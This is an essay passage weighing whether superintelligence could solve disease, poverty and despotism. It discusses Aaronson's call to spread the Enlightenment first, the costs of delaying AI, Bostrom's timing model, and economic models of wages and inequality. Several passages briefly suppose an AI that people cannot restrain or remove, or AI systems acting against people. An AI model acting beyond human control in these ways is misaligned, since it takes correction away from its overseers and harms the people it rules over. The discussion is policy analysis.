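| Disease | Yes for vaccines and many drugs, less so for long-term care | Yes, by counting cases and deaths | Yes for vaccines, no for dementia |
| Ecological collapse | Yes for clean power, no for most habitat loss | Yes for emissions, less so for ecosystems | Yes for solar panels and batteries, rarely for restoring ecosystems |

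Sarewitz and Nelson thought that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air passed all three tests, because they act directly on the gas, whatever happens in the rest of the energy system. But as the problem of holding out shows, a fix can pass every test even if nobody is willing to pay for it. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz treat the tests as a way to screen technologies, as one step in a wider process of choosing them and making policy.

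Superintelligence would probably weaken the third rule before the others, since it might invent a working technology where none exists. It could also weaken the first rule. A machine that tutors each child individually and adapts to the child's mistakes would carry out much more of the process that produces learning than a textbook does, though the child would still have to want to learn. The second rule looks more durable, because people who disagree about what counts as success often want different things.

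In his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, the writer Evgeny Morozov criticises "solutionism", the habit of treating messy social situations as tidy problems with computable answers. One of his examples is a rubbish bin that photographed what people threw away and put the pictures on Facebook to encourage recycling. It might work, but people would recycle for approval or points rather than out of concern for the environment. Morozov also thinks that some of the inefficiency engineers want to remove is valuable. This is a weak objection to a measles vaccine, which prevents deaths without removing anything valuable, but it applies better to politics. A legislature that takes two years to pass a law looks inefficient, but the delay may give opponents time to stop a bad one.

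### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a broader version of these doubts to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They use "normal" to mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that it will transform the economy over decades, because several slow steps separate a new capability from its effects on society. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, as they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

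"AI as Normal Technology" uses "invention" for the development of new methods, such as large language models, "innovation" for turning those methods into products, and "adoption" for the decision to use them. Organisations and laws then have to adapt. Invention can move fast because a laboratory can test a new model on a computer within hours. Products take longer because they have to work in places the laboratory did not anticipate. In one of the essay's examples, a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals.

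Adoption then depends on habits. The 2025 guide notes that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Reorganising work is slower still. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* explains that electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories, partly because owners had to redesign the whole building around many small motors instead of one large engine. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious. Speeding up one stage does not remove the delays in the others, which is also true of Amodei's limiting factors.

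Narayanan's test case is software engineering, where AI adoption has been fastest. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he says that AI already writes most code but has not made engineers obsolete. By his account, writing code is only about a third of the job. Engineers also decide what to build, then check the result, maintain it and take responsibility for it, and this work has grown to fill the time saved. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, objected that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. This is a serious objection, since a new company does not have to wait for an old one to change, but a country can't so easily replace its courts and civil service.

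Critics also question the claim that each generation of AI must learn from wide use before the next can improve much. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that a system which becomes superhuman at coding would pick up general skills, and could then advance in other areas with little feedback from the world. But according to *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, automating the economy would still involve court cases, regulations and old computer systems, however fast the models improved.

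Narayanan has since qualified the argument. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor said that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI that redesigned itself would still face outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan was defending the framework as one that holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from self-improvement. He still thought that nothing a company achieved in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October he defended the general view on The Ezra Klein Show, in *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

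The qualification matters here because a Singularity would be such a discontinuity. The framework gives good reasons to expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly on the way to superintelligence, but it is much less informative about what happens afterwards.

### Superintelligence as more than a tool

Most of these doubts depend on treating technology as a tool that people use. But a superintelligence could also negotiate, persuade people, run organisations and design institutions. Laws and bureaucracies consist of things that people do, partly because of what they know, what others offer them and whom they trust. A machine far better than any diplomat or administrator could influence all of these directly. On this view, bad institutions are one more problem for superintelligence to solve, and the critics are wrong to treat them as a limit on what it can do.

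The argument is quite convincing where people fail to cooperate because bargaining is difficult. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states fight when a settlement would usually leave both better off. Part of his answer was that each side hides how strong it is and how little it would accept. Two governments could each give their worst acceptable terms to a trusted machine, which could report whether a deal was possible without revealing either side's terms. The machine could also check whether a hundred countries were keeping a climate agreement, at far lower cost than human inspectors. This would help most with disputes where everybody would prefer a deal.

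Fearon also found that states fight because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain once the balance of power changes. Intelligence helps less with this problem. A dictator might accept a comfortable exile if he could be sure that the next government would not put him on trial, but even the cleverest contract doesn't bind that government unless somebody can enforce it. A superintelligence could enforce it, but only if people first gave it power over governments, and getting them to agree to that is a political problem of the same kind.

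Abundance would make some conflicts cheap to settle. Suppose that closing a country's coal mines would cost their owners $10 billion. If the country produces $100 billion a year, compensating them fully would take a tenth of a year's output. If output grew a hundredfold and the owners' loss stayed the same, it would take a thousandth. But if the amount a ruler can take from the economy also grew a hundredfold, the payment needed to get him to give up power would rise just as fast. Money also does little to settle disputes over rank, or over a holy site that two religious groups want to control.

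Persuasion is more uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* disputes this. Even if the prediction is correct, it would still allow AI to persuade people to do things that benefit them, such as vaccinating their children. Persuading a dictator to give up power is much closer to what the prediction rules out. If AI does turn out to be extraordinarily persuasive, the dictator can also use it to persuade his subjects.

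Designing a good institution also does not ensure that people will live by it. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticise writers who expect human-level AI to remove the faults of human institutions and leave only progress. Farrell compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which Sahay (2026), in *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, describes as compressed pictures of a complex society that lose some detail. A superintelligence could presumably build a much better picture, but it would still need people to tell it the truth about what they do and want, and those who benefit from the present arrangement have reasons to lie.

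The largest assumption is that the machine would work for everybody. Mitchell Porter, another of Aaronson's readers, stated it openly in 2008 when he described the goal as ensuring that the first intelligence to strongly exceed ours was an ideal moral agent by the standards implicit in human nature. If developers managed that, much of the critics' case would no longer apply, since the machine would supply the good intentions that Toyama found missing. But a superintelligence that served one government or company would negotiate and persuade on its owner's behalf. One that acted for everyone without waiting for their consent might overcome every hold-out and depose every dictator. If people could not then restrain or remove it, they would still live under a form of despotism, however well it treated them.

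## Whether the Enlightenment should be completed first

If a superintelligence would do what its owners wanted, its effects would depend heavily on the people and institutions that exist when it arrives. Aaronson similarly ended *The Singularity Is Far* by suggesting that before people transcend the human condition and upload their brains to computers, a reasonable first step might be to bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that "still hasn't gotten the message". During the Enlightenment, European and American thinkers argued that people should settle questions by reason and evidence instead of authority, and that individuals have rights no ruler may take away.

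Aaronson's post originally dated the Enlightenment to the 17th century. He changed this to the 18th after a reader called AlainR objected, though he noted that many scholars think it began in the 17th. He gave no source for his claim that 98% of the world hadn't got the message, and he probably didn't mean the figure as a measurement. Still, 2% of humanity in 2008 was about 135 million people, fewer than half the population of the United States, so by his figure most people in rich countries hadn't got the message either.

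### What Aaronson was asking for

The Enlightenment-completion view, in its strict form, is that reason, science and individual rights should reach most of humanity before it takes on any more disruptive technology. Aaronson held a weaker view. He told one reader that getting everyone on Earth up to speed was obviously not a prerequisite for further progress. But he thought that reaching more people would help progress and, more importantly, "would increase the chance of progress being applied to sane ends".

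Another reader, Patrick, worried that spreading the Enlightenment makes people consume more and so brings ecological ruin closer, citing China and India. Aaronson, who wanted to spread a self-questioning scientific attitude, replied that people take its products, such as cars and electric power, while rejecting the attitude itself.

This fits well with Toyama's amplification thesis. If technology magnifies the intentions people already have, better intentions would lead to better results. It is less clear that spreading the attitude widely would change how superintelligence turns out. A few companies are building the most capable AI, and their staff already have about as much scientific education as anyone. Teaching a billion farmers to weigh evidence would not change what those companies do next year, but it could matter over a generation or two, because voters and officials influence what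 companies are allowed to do.

### The Singularity as the Enlightenment's fulfilment

The rival view is that the Singularity would itself finish what the Enlightenment began. The hope behind this view goes back at least to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in *Progress of the Human Mind* hoped for equality between nations, more equality within each nation, and the perfection of humanity. He wrote the book while hiding from arrest during the French Revolution, and it was published in 1795, the year after he died in prison. In its last chapter, *10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, he argued that people who can predict nature from its laws should also be able to sketch their own future from their history. He expected diseases to disappear as doctors discovered their causes, and thought the average lifespan would eventually have no limit that anyone could name.

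Condorcet predicted medical progress more accurately than political progress. Life expectancy in France was around 30 years in his time, while *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives nearly 74 for the whole world today. He thought that progress might slow but would never reverse, short of some general cataclysm. The share of humanity living under autocracy is smaller now than in 1795, but it has risen since 2005 without any such cataclysm.

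The sociologist James Hughes traces transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of the human body and mind through technology, to Enlightenment ideas. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) notes that Benjamin Franklin and William Godwin expected people to conquer death, disease and oppression. Kurzweil expects machines to achieve much of this through the Singularity. If he is right, putting the Enlightenment first could delay the technology most likely to spread it, since a superintelligence could tutor every child on Earth.

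*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a sceptic's general argument against its own advice, which holds that people should work only on alignment now and leave other problems until later. The sceptic reasons that if superintelligence turns out badly misaligned, no other preparation will matter, and if it turns out well, people can use it to solve their other problems. The argument is fairly good for dementia, because a cure would be just as useful if a machine found it. It is much weaker for despotism, because a superintelligence that faithfully served a dictator would count as a success from his point of view, and his subjects might then have no way to remove him.

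Hughes (2010), himself a transhumanist, doubts that the movement can simply inherit the Enlightenment's hopes. *Contradictions from the Enlightenment Roots of Transhumanism* lists several tensions that came with those hopes. Transhumanists tend to expect unstoppable progress, although a scientific view of history leaves the future open. Their faith in government by reason can also end up justifying technocratic authoritarianism, in which experts rule without answering to the people.

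Enlightenment thinkers disagreed about whether progress was inevitable. In *Problems of Transhumanism*, Hughes (2010) quotes the French philosopher Denis Diderot wondering whether everything might be sinking into one large, inert mass. Hughes adds that natural selection gives no support to the idea of progress, since many species have died out. Some transhumanists agree, and in 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the association Humanity+ rewrote its declaration to include the warning that "not all change is progress". Hughes, who calls his position technoprogressive, argues that technological progress depends on political progress and that neither is inevitable. If he is right, the Singularity cannot complete the Enlightenment without political progress, a view fairly close to Aaronson's.

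The appeal of technocratic rule is harder to overcome. Hughes prefers liberal democracy, but he admitted that he too would be tempted by enlightened despotism by a machine if he became convinced it was the only way forward. In The New Atlantis, Charles Rubin replied that human despots who granted liberal reforms weakened their own hold on power, while rule by superintelligence would be designed to be permanent.

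### Reason in the service of domination

The German philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno would have doubted both views. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which they wrote in exile during the Second World War, they argued that the Enlightenment was meant to free people from fear by teaching them to control nature, but that in the process reason was reduced to finding efficient means to any given end. People cannot use this kind of reason to judge whether an end is wrong. And people who learn to see nature as material to measure and control can come to see one another in the same way.

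Germany was their obvious example. By 1933 it had won more Nobel prizes in science than any other country, and the Nazis made good use of its chemists, engineers and record keepers. Aaronson could reply that the Nazis had thrown out individual rights, so theirs was at most half an Enlightenment. That is fair, but it means a country can adopt some parts of the Enlightenment without the others. Aaronson complained that people accept the products of science, such as cars, without the scientific attitude. A government can also accept both science and the scientific attitude in its laboratories while rejecting individual rights. Anyone who wants to spread the Enlightenment to reduce the danger from AI therefore has to say which part should come first, and to guard against despotism it should be individual rights.

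The objection is more damaging to the view that superintelligence would complete the Enlightenment, because a machine that pursues any goal its owner sets with enormous skill, without evaluating the goal, is very nearly what Horkheimer and Adorno feared. But their argument shows only that reason can serve domination, not that more reasoning makes domination more likely. Dictators who censor scholars and journalists evidently think that some kinds of reasoning threaten them. Horkheimer and Adorno themselves thought that a free society was impossible without enlightened thinking. They wanted reason to examine itself, which sounds much like Aaronson's self-questioning attitude.

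### Whether anyone can choose the order

Hanson granted in *Aaronson on Singularity* that people might prefer to complete the Enlightenment first, but denied that they could choose when things happen. No single person or government controls AI, but people do try to influence the timing. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. These conditions are a much smaller version of Aaronson's first step, which was to enlighten nearly everybody, since they require only evidence and consent about one technology.

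The usual reply is that anyone who stops will lose to those who continue. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the United States would hand China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone. It pointed out that shortly after the statement appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, agrees that developers who worry about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem.

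But a country that builds superintelligence also endangers itself, unlike one that refuses to cut emissions, which gains while others bear the harm. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country and losing control of the machine is worth minus 100. If the chance of losing control is 5%, racing is worth 4.5 on average (95% of 10, minus 5% of 100). If the chance is 20%, racing is worth minus 12. A country that believed the higher figure would not want to race even if it were sure to win. It might still race if it expected its rival to do so anyway, because then stopping would not keep it safe. So countries that agreed the risk was high would mainly need a way to check on one another, while countries that thought it was low would have a strong reason to cheat. Shared beliefs about the risk could therefore settle the order, though Hanson was right that wishing doesn't.

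James Miller, another of Aaronson's readers, thought that changing the minds of 98% of humanity might be harder than reaching the Singularity, especially as many governments and religions don't want their people to embrace the Enlightenment. Travis, who had argued that poverty is the default human condition, thought technical progress was easier because people can agree on it. Aaronson's readers could fairly quickly agree on a correct proof of a famous theorem, but they would probably never agree on how to fix the world politically. Events since 2008 support Miller's view, as AI has advanced much faster than Aaronson guessed, while democracy has lost ground. This is a strong objection to delaying technology until the whole world is enlightened. It barely affects Aaronson's weaker claim, because educating another hundred million people could still help even if the job is never finished.

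Mitchell Porter replied that humanity does not have the luxury of achieving universal well-being first, and that people can divide the labour, each asking what is most important and where they can best contribute. This is sensible advice about careers, but it doesn't settle which project should finish first. If some people build AI while others build schools and courts, superintelligence may still arrive decades before the courts work well.

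Others thought Aaronson had offered a false choice. A reader called panefsky said the same argument would apply to every area of research, since one could always ask why anybody should study language software while people are starving a few miles away. Michael Vassar doubted that Aaronson would want physicists to stop until everyone had learned existing physics, and asked whether he would have said the same in the 19th century. This is a good answer for most inventions. Vaccines have saved the children of people who never accepted the scientific attitude, and nobody would be better off if vaccine researchers had waited for those parents to accept it. The comparison is weaker if the first superintelligence cannot be corrected, and Vladimir Nesov argued in the same discussion that failing to get it exactly right the first time would leave no chance to reconsider. Societies can usually recover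 from bad early uses of an ordinary invention, so they have less reason to wait until they are wise enough to use it well.

### Protective technologies and technological adolescence

More recent writers have looked for an order that people could bring about. In a 2001 essay on human extinction, Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect people against the dangerous ones. For example, before cheap tools for designing viruses become common, governments might pay for factories that can make a new vaccine within weeks. The declaration that Hughes helped Humanity+ adopt in 2009 is similarly concerned with how best to "reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications".

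Bostrom's principle avoids Miller's objection because it doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs about religion or government. It also partly avoids Hanson's, because a rich foundation can speed up a vaccine factory without anyone else's agreement, although slowing down a rival's weapon would be harder to do alone. The principle leaves open when superintelligence should be developed, and can even be a reason to hurry. Bostrom thought it might be better to have superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology, while nanotechnology could not protect them from a dangerous superintelligence.

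Amodei shares Aaronson's worry about maturity but does not propose completing the Enlightenment first. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 companion to *Machines of Loving Grace*, recalls a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer would like to ask an alien civilisation how it survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei thinks humanity is about to enter the same stage, a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", and he finds it deeply unclear whether our political and social systems are mature enough for the power they will get. He worries that AI systems might act against people, that terrorists might use them to kill, that a dictator or company might use them to seize power, and that they might cause mass unemployment or other upheaval simply by changing the world so fast. He favours limited rules now, with stronger ones if evidence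 of concrete danger appears.

Amodei expects humanity to grow up during the transition because he thinks there will be no time to do it beforehand. The comparison to adolescence is perhaps too comforting, since most teenagers grow up without anyone planning it, but legislatures and courts may not improve with age. Amodei also runs one of the companies bringing the transition about, and calling it "inevitable" makes his own choices seem less important than they are.

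### What a year of waiting costs

About 62 million people die each year, according to StatisticsTimes' *World death and birth rate* (2024). If superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lose 62 million lives. But Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population at around 8.2 billion, so if people use the year to make the machine safer, each percentage point they take off the risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average. A one-year delay therefore saves as many lives as it loses if it reduces the risk by about 0.75 percentage points (62/82), for example from 5% to 4.25%.

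The assumption that superintelligence would prevent every death is very optimistic. If it prevented only half of them in its first year, a cut of about 0.38 points would be enough. Doctors already know how to prevent most deaths of young children, so a serious attempt to bring science and decent government to more people might save some of those children without superintelligence.

The calculation also leaves out everyone not yet born. If the future would hold a thousand people for each person now alive, and they all counted equally, a cut in extinction risk of less than a thousandth of a percentage point would justify a year's delay. This is roughly why Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

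If only people now alive count, the strict version of the Enlightenment-completion view is hard to defend. By Aaronson's figures, the Enlightenment had taken more than two centuries to reach 2% of humanity, so completing it in fifty years would be extremely fast. At the present rate, 3.1 billion people would die in those fifty years, about 38% of the number alive today. The wait would break even only if it cut the risk of extinction by 38 percentage points, which is impossible unless the risk starts at 38% or more. Better medicine would reduce the deaths in the meantime, but probably not by enough to justify the wait for anyone who thinks the risk is 5 or 10%.

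### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the years of life of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where x is the chance that launching kills everyone. This holds for any x below 97%.

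People can also wait while safety improves. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the chance that a launch today kills everyone, and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. He sets the yearly risk of dying at 1/40 before superintelligence (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁). If the part in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is zero when p is 5%, about eight months when p is 20%, and about nine years when p is 50%.

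Bostrom's model requires a much larger cut in risk to justify waiting than the simple sum does. Starting from a 5% risk, a one-year wait breaks even only if it lowers the risk to about 2.7%, which is three times the 0.75-point cut the simple sum requires. Most of the difference comes from setting m₀, the annual death rate, at 1/40, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Actual deaths come mostly in old age, and much of the world's population is young. With the real death rate in the formula, the best delay in the 20% example rises from eight months to roughly a decade. Forty years is a reasonable figure for how long people have left, but spreading the deaths evenly over time makes short delays look much more harmful than they are.

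Bostrom adds that caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the best delay, while expecting a much better life after superintelligence shortens it. He also thinks safety work will go fastest just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can test it. He therefore advises moving quickly until then and pausing briefly before deploying the system widely, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He agrees with Hanson that nobody fully controls the timing, and warns that a badly run pause could shift the work to militaries or less cooperative states, or require policing so strict that it leads towards totalitarian rule.

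In Bostrom's model, the poor also have a reason to object to waiting. Like the old and the sick, they have less to lose if superintelligence goes wrong and more to gain if it goes right, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier. But the poor gain only if the treatments reach them, and Bostrom largely leaves the question of who gets what out of the paper. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* thought it more likely that powerful people would align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which could be worse than death. Another objected that existing people care about the future of humanity as well as their own lifespans. Bostrom replied that he regarded the interests of existing people as only one part of ethics, but a part worth working out separately. He also accepted that better longevity medicine would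 make a longer wait reasonable.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises both Bostrom and Amodei, and objects that nobody has asked humanity whether it consents to superintelligence. He thinks that at the very least a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone builds it. A fair vote would be hard to hold at present, because about three-quarters of humanity lives under autocracy and informed consent requires free debate as well as a ballot. Meeting Häggström's condition would therefore require a good part of the Enlightenment that Aaronson wanted to spread.

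## Economic models: growth, wages and poverty

Bostrom's timing model mostly leaves out who would get what superintelligence produces. Economists have tried to work this out with models that treat the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. These models are fairly informative about growth and wages but less so about poverty, which also depends on who owns the machines and whether the owners share.

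### How machines could speed up growth

A factory owner who keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If machines could operate, repair and build other machines, this limit would disappear. If a group of robots and factories could make a complete copy of itself in two years, and its owners used all of its output to make copies, the group would double every two years. That is growth of about 41% a year, even without new inventions. Real growth would be slower, because owners would want to consume some of the output and machines wear out.

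Machines that did research could speed up growth further, with Good's intelligence explosion as the extreme case. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so doubling research doesn't necessarily double progress.

Both processes slow down if some tasks still need people. The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links", because a shortage of any one of them holds back everything else, much as Amodei's limiting factors hold back research. In their model, if machines did a share β of all tasks at practically no cost and every worker moved to the remaining tasks, output would rise to

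[1/(1 − β)]^(1/(1 − σ))

times what people could produce without machines. Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at 0.3, which means not very easily. Automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 2.7, automating 90% multiplies it by 27, and automating 99% multiplies it by about 720. Only at 100% does the limit disappear. So an economy that was stuck at 90% could become very rich, but its growth would eventually fall to the speed at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

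To measure how quickly tasks were automated in the past, they had a ChatGPT research tool list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate when each was automated. They call this measurement "heroic", and it does seem to rely on bold assumptions. They found that if private businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had kept improving, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened.

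They then projected the model forward under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in business generally, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model must leave out something important, such as the limited supply of energy or land.

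Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will not speed up much until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist (2026) summarises his view as a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, although Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. Jones adds that weak links could make the dangers arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

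Others think this is much too slow. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of another version of the paper. Its forecast is higher because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

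The disagreement is about how many tasks a machine smarter than any person could not take over, and for how long. The slower projection is a reasonable guide if AI spreads as earlier machines did, but a poor one for a Singularity, in which the past is by definition a weak basis for prediction.

### What happens to wages

Once a machine can do a task, nobody has to pay a person more for it than the machine would cost. In the Jones and Tonetti model, a firm switches to machines as soon as they are cheaper, so the hourly wage for the task cannot stay above

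w = r × (a/b)

where r is the cost of running the machine for an hour, a is what a worker produces in an hour, and b is what the machine produces. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and processes 10 invoices in that time, while a machine costs $6 an hour and processes 60. The machine's cost is 10 cents an invoice, so the clerk's hour is now worth at most $1. If the machine's running cost halves, the limit falls to 50 cents.

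The clerk can escape this limit by moving to a task that machines can't do. Such tasks often pay better as machines improve, because cheap output elsewhere makes the remaining human work more valuable. This is largely why two centuries of automation have raised wages. Workers can escape this way as long as there are enough of these tasks for the people who need them.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates how output and wages change on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people do. If machines take over 1% of tasks a year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If they take over all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse,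 but they recover when progress slows.

Wages can collapse early because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that are left. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and investment in equipment, which raises wages by making the remaining workers more productive. A country could therefore have falling wages and a booming economy at the same time.

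In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo looks further ahead, to a world with AGI and a great deal of computing power. He finds that wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of bookkeeping takes 500 units of computing, and each unit could earn 2 cents elsewhere, the bookkeeper's hour is worth $10. Better software that needs only 50 units would cut this to $1, unless computing became more valuable in other uses.

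Restrepo also finds that labour's share of total income approaches zero, but this would not necessarily make workers poorer. If workers earn 60 out of a total of 100, and the total grows to 10,000 while their pay stays the same, their share falls from 60% to 0.6%. Many might also keep their jobs. Fortune (2026) reports his argument that much human work isn't important enough to automate, because computing power would have better uses. But keeping a job would not protect a worker's pay, because the computing needed to replace them would still set the wage.

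Cheap machines also make goods cheaper, which helps people whose pay has stopped rising. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show that if production needs only labour and equipment, and the long-run interest rate doesn't change, workers must eventually gain from better technology, because investors keep adding equipment. But workers can lose if production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land, because landowners may take more than the total gain. Poor people spend much of their income on food, so competition for farmland from solar farms or robot factories could hurt them even if manufactured goods became almost free.

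### Who owns the machines

If wages stop growing with the economy, most of the gains go to whoever owns the machines, software and land. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel use this point to revive Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more hammers, each hammer became less valuable and the workers who could use them became more valuable, which raised wages. Full automation would end this effect because hammers would no longer need people to use them.

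Owners of capital have historically received between 20% and 40% of income in developed countries. Trammell and Patel expect this share to approach 100%, which would make incomes about as unequal as the ownership of productive assets. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and over 0.9 for holdings of public shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for incomes might reach 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

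Inequality could then keep growing. If one fortune grows by 10% a year and another by 8%, the ratio of the first to the second rises 2.5-fold over 50 years. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain the inequality. The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories could be built anywhere. An investor who sends all new investment abroad needs around a decade to have twice as much there as at home if the return is 5% a year, but no more than a year if it is 100%.

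Several critics object to the assumptions. *Dos Capital*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that many are implicit and unlikely to hold, including that the world will go on supporting human life. Property is worth little if machines don't respect it. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the claim that labour's share will vanish from the claim that only a capital tax can help, and notes that the argument involves many other questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. The claim that only a capital tax can help seems too strong, since Trammell and Patel themselves suggest helping small investors pool their savings, and a government could also give every citizen shares in the machines.

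People may also want some things because a person made them. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that there could be a large market for human writers and performers, though it admits that this may be wishful thinking. If such a market develops, labour remains a weak link and keeps some of its value. But the demand would come from people with money, and a farmer in rural Mozambique would be badly placed to meet it.

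As with Toyama's amplification, extreme poverty could end while inequality grew, if the people at the bottom received enough. About a quarter of Americans already have no wealth or are in debt. People without wealth would depend on whatever their work still earned and on what others gave them.

### Poor countries and cheap labour

Nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their own labour, according to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026). The report estimates that raising poor workers' earnings towards those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut poverty by nearly half. A technology that made labour less valuable would tend to increase poverty.

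Many countries have escaped poverty by using cheap labour to make clothes, toys and electronics for rich ones. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* compares a garment worker on $3 a day with an American on $150. A machine that did the same sewing for $20 a day would replace the American but not the garment worker. At $2 a day it would replace both, and perhaps even before its cost fell that far, since a factory near its customers saves on shipping. Low wages therefore protect poor workers for a while, but they would lose that protection if their pay rose much.

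Korinek and Stiglitz show how this could make a whole country poorer while the world gets richer. Suppose world output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. A new technology raises output to 110 but cuts the workers' share to half, so they get 55. A country that has only labour to sell would lose about 8% of its income. Within one country, the government could tax the winners and compensate the losers. But there is no world government to do this between countries, and national governments mostly look after their own citizens. Countries that export oil or metals could lose income in the same way if AI helps manufacturers use less of them.

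The result depends on what the technology does. Korinek and Stiglitz also describe inventions that make labour more valuable, such as microscopes and medical tests, which help people focus their attention where it is useful. An AI system that helps a nurse diagnose patients could make the nurse's work more valuable in the same way, although few such systems have reached the poorest places so far.

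Trammell and Patel expect full automation to slow or stop poor countries' progress in catching up with rich ones. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly because imported equipment made their many workers far more productive. Without that advantage, each country's income would depend roughly on how much capital it started with. Natural resources would not make up for this, because they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries.

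If export factories closed, most of the very poorest people would lose the route that people in South Korea and China took out of poverty. They wouldn't lose jobs, because they have never worked in those factories.

### Checking Amodei's dream scenario

Amodei's dream scenario has poor countries growing by 20% a year, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Income per person is roughly $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $13,000 in China, so it would have to rise 6.5 times. At 20% a year this takes

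ln(6.5)/ln(1.20) ≈ 10.3 years

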